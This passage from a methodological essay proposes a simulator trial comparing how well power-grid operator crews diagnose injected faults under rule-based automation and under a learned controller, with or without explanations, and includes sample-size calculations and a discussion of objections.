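The project already has much of what it needs to add such a measure. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes perturbation agents that corrupt the AI's inputs without changing the real state of the simulated grid. The paper scores the AI's performance. If operators received the resulting advice while the true measurements were available elsewhere on their screens, the same agents would test whether operators noticed that the advice was wrong.

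### Earlier experiments with failures and wrong advice

Some researchers assume the effect that such a trial would measure. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) rests on the assumption that explanations that read well but are wrong mislead operators, and it acknowledges that no operators took part. It suggests that asking even about ten participants to pick out the corrupted explanations would help. Ten people could reveal a very large effect. If none of them spotted a given corrupted explanation, the true share of people who would spot it is probably below 26 percent, but if five did, the share could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent.

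*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied the correctness of explanations and tested how well people could predict an AI's decisions. Compared with fully correct explanations, prediction accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower when explanations were 70 percent correct and 16.5 points lower at 55 percent. The drop at 85 percent was small enough to be due to chance. Even with fully correct explanations, some people did very well while others stayed near chance. An average score would hide this difference, which matters because diagnosis depends on whoever is on shift.

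A test of operators could borrow methods from two other experiments. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people recruited online to receive explanations or not, and tested whether they could recognise the causes of an agent's failures. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians worked through 12 simulated emergencies. They had no AI support in three, a display of relevant information in three, and information with recommendations in six. The researchers controlled the supposed AI and made its advice right 75 percent of the time, so they knew when it was wrong.

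### A comparative trial

A trial for power grids could combine these methods. Crews of two operators would run the same simulated grid with either well-tuned rule-based automation or a learned controller. Half the runs with each type of control would include explanations. For rule-based automation, the screen would show which rule had acted and on what measurement. For the learned controller, it would show the explanation its vendor proposes to supply. The simulator would have to model voltage realistically, which rules out Grid2Op in its usual form.

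The testers would use the same set of conditions under both controllers, for example:

- a voltage sensor that reads too low;
- a weakened actuator, with the controller making up for the loss;
- a relay that trips at a lower voltage than the rules require;
- two controllers that are stable alone but oscillate together;
- no fault at all.

The last condition shows how often crews find faults that are not there. In some runs the explanation would also be wrong, as it may be in real operation.

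Each crew would state its diagnosis in its own words, because a list of possible faults could hint at the answer. Judges who did not know which controller or display the crew had used would compare the diagnosis with the injected fault. The main outcome would be whether the crew diagnosed the fault correctly before the deadline. The testers should record the crew's actions separately, since the operators at Three Mile Island could have saved the core without knowing that the valve was open.

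The deadline for diagnosis is hard to set because the same fault develops differently under different controllers. A learned controller might hold the voltage steady for an extra ten minutes and then fail abruptly. Testers could first run each case without a crew, trying the available remedies at different times to find the last moment at which one still works. They should report results for this deadline, to show whether operators could have prevented the harm, and for a fixed deadline, to show whether the controller made the fault harder to understand.

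### How many crew runs

Suppose crews diagnose 80 percent of faults in time under rule-based automation and 60 percent under the learned controller. The usual formula for the number of runs needed with each controller is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that does not exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real one at 80 percent. The trial would therefore need about 160 runs in total. Detecting smaller differences or answering more detailed questions would take many more.

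| What the trial has to detect | Total runs |
|---|---|
| A fall from 80% to 60% | 160 |
| A fall from 80% to 70% | 580 |
| Explanations that raise the learned controller's figure from 60% to 80% but leave the rule-based figure at 80% | 560 |

These totals assume every run is independent, but some crews are better than others. If each crew did eight runs with only one controller, and results within a crew had a correlation of 0.1, the required number of runs would rise by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. The simplest comparison would then take about 34 crews. TenneT's GridOptions tool had eight users when researchers evaluated it, enough for four crews, so several grid companies would have to take part.

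Testing each crew with both controllers would require fewer crews, but what a crew learned in early runs would affect its later ones. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for experiments with this problem. The NRC advises balancing the scenarios and their order across crews, because random assignment removes bias only when there are many crews.

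Adding crews cannot make up for testing too few kinds of fault. Suppose the difference between the controllers varies across kinds of fault with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With four kinds, the average difference has a standard error of at least 20/√4 = 10 points, however many crews take part. With sixteen kinds, that minimum falls to 5 points.

Random sampling would rarely produce the interactions of most interest. If a dangerous one occurs once in 1,000 simulated days, 160 random days have an 85 percent chance of containing none. Testers therefore have to inject interactions deliberately, but they can test only some of them, because 50 component faults form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Their results apply to the combinations they chose, which may be easier or harder to diagnose than those that occur in service.

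### Objections to such a trial

Testers cannot inject an interaction that nobody has imagined, which is the kind that concerned Perrow. They can still surprise the crew by keeping the scenario from them. This would reproduce the situation at Three Mile Island, where operators struggled with a fault that engineers elsewhere had already described. Testers can also borrow incidents from other companies or use a search program to look for harmful combinations, as ZODIAC does for mobile networks. Operators would probably still diagnose wholly new interactions less often than they diagnose the test scenarios, because the people who designed the displays would not have had those interactions in mind.

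Crews in a test also expect trouble. The NRC warns that participants may try to excel because they know someone is watching, and that a test may lack the usual conflict between safety and production. Long runs without a fault would reduce this effect. Comparing two controllers under the same conditions also helps, but only partly. Alert crews might overcome the learned controller's opacity in the simulator but not at the end of a night shift, in which case the trial would understate the difference between the controllers.

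The time required is a serious objection to testing controllers that change often. At 45 minutes a run, 160 runs take 120 hours of simulator time, not counting training and analysis. A regulator could require less testing when approving a single design. If 14 different crews all diagnosed a given fault in time, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that the success rate was above 80 percent. If one crew failed, it would need 21 successes from 22 crews for the same confidence.

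Even that would be too much to repeat after every retraining. The NRC accepts that a modification may not need validation if it barely changes the operators' tasks, but a retrained policy can leave those tasks unchanged and still respond much more strongly to voltage. Engineers could instead rerun the test scenarios without operators after each retraining and compare the records with the earlier ones. They would bring operators back only if the new policy changed what operators see or how long they have to act.
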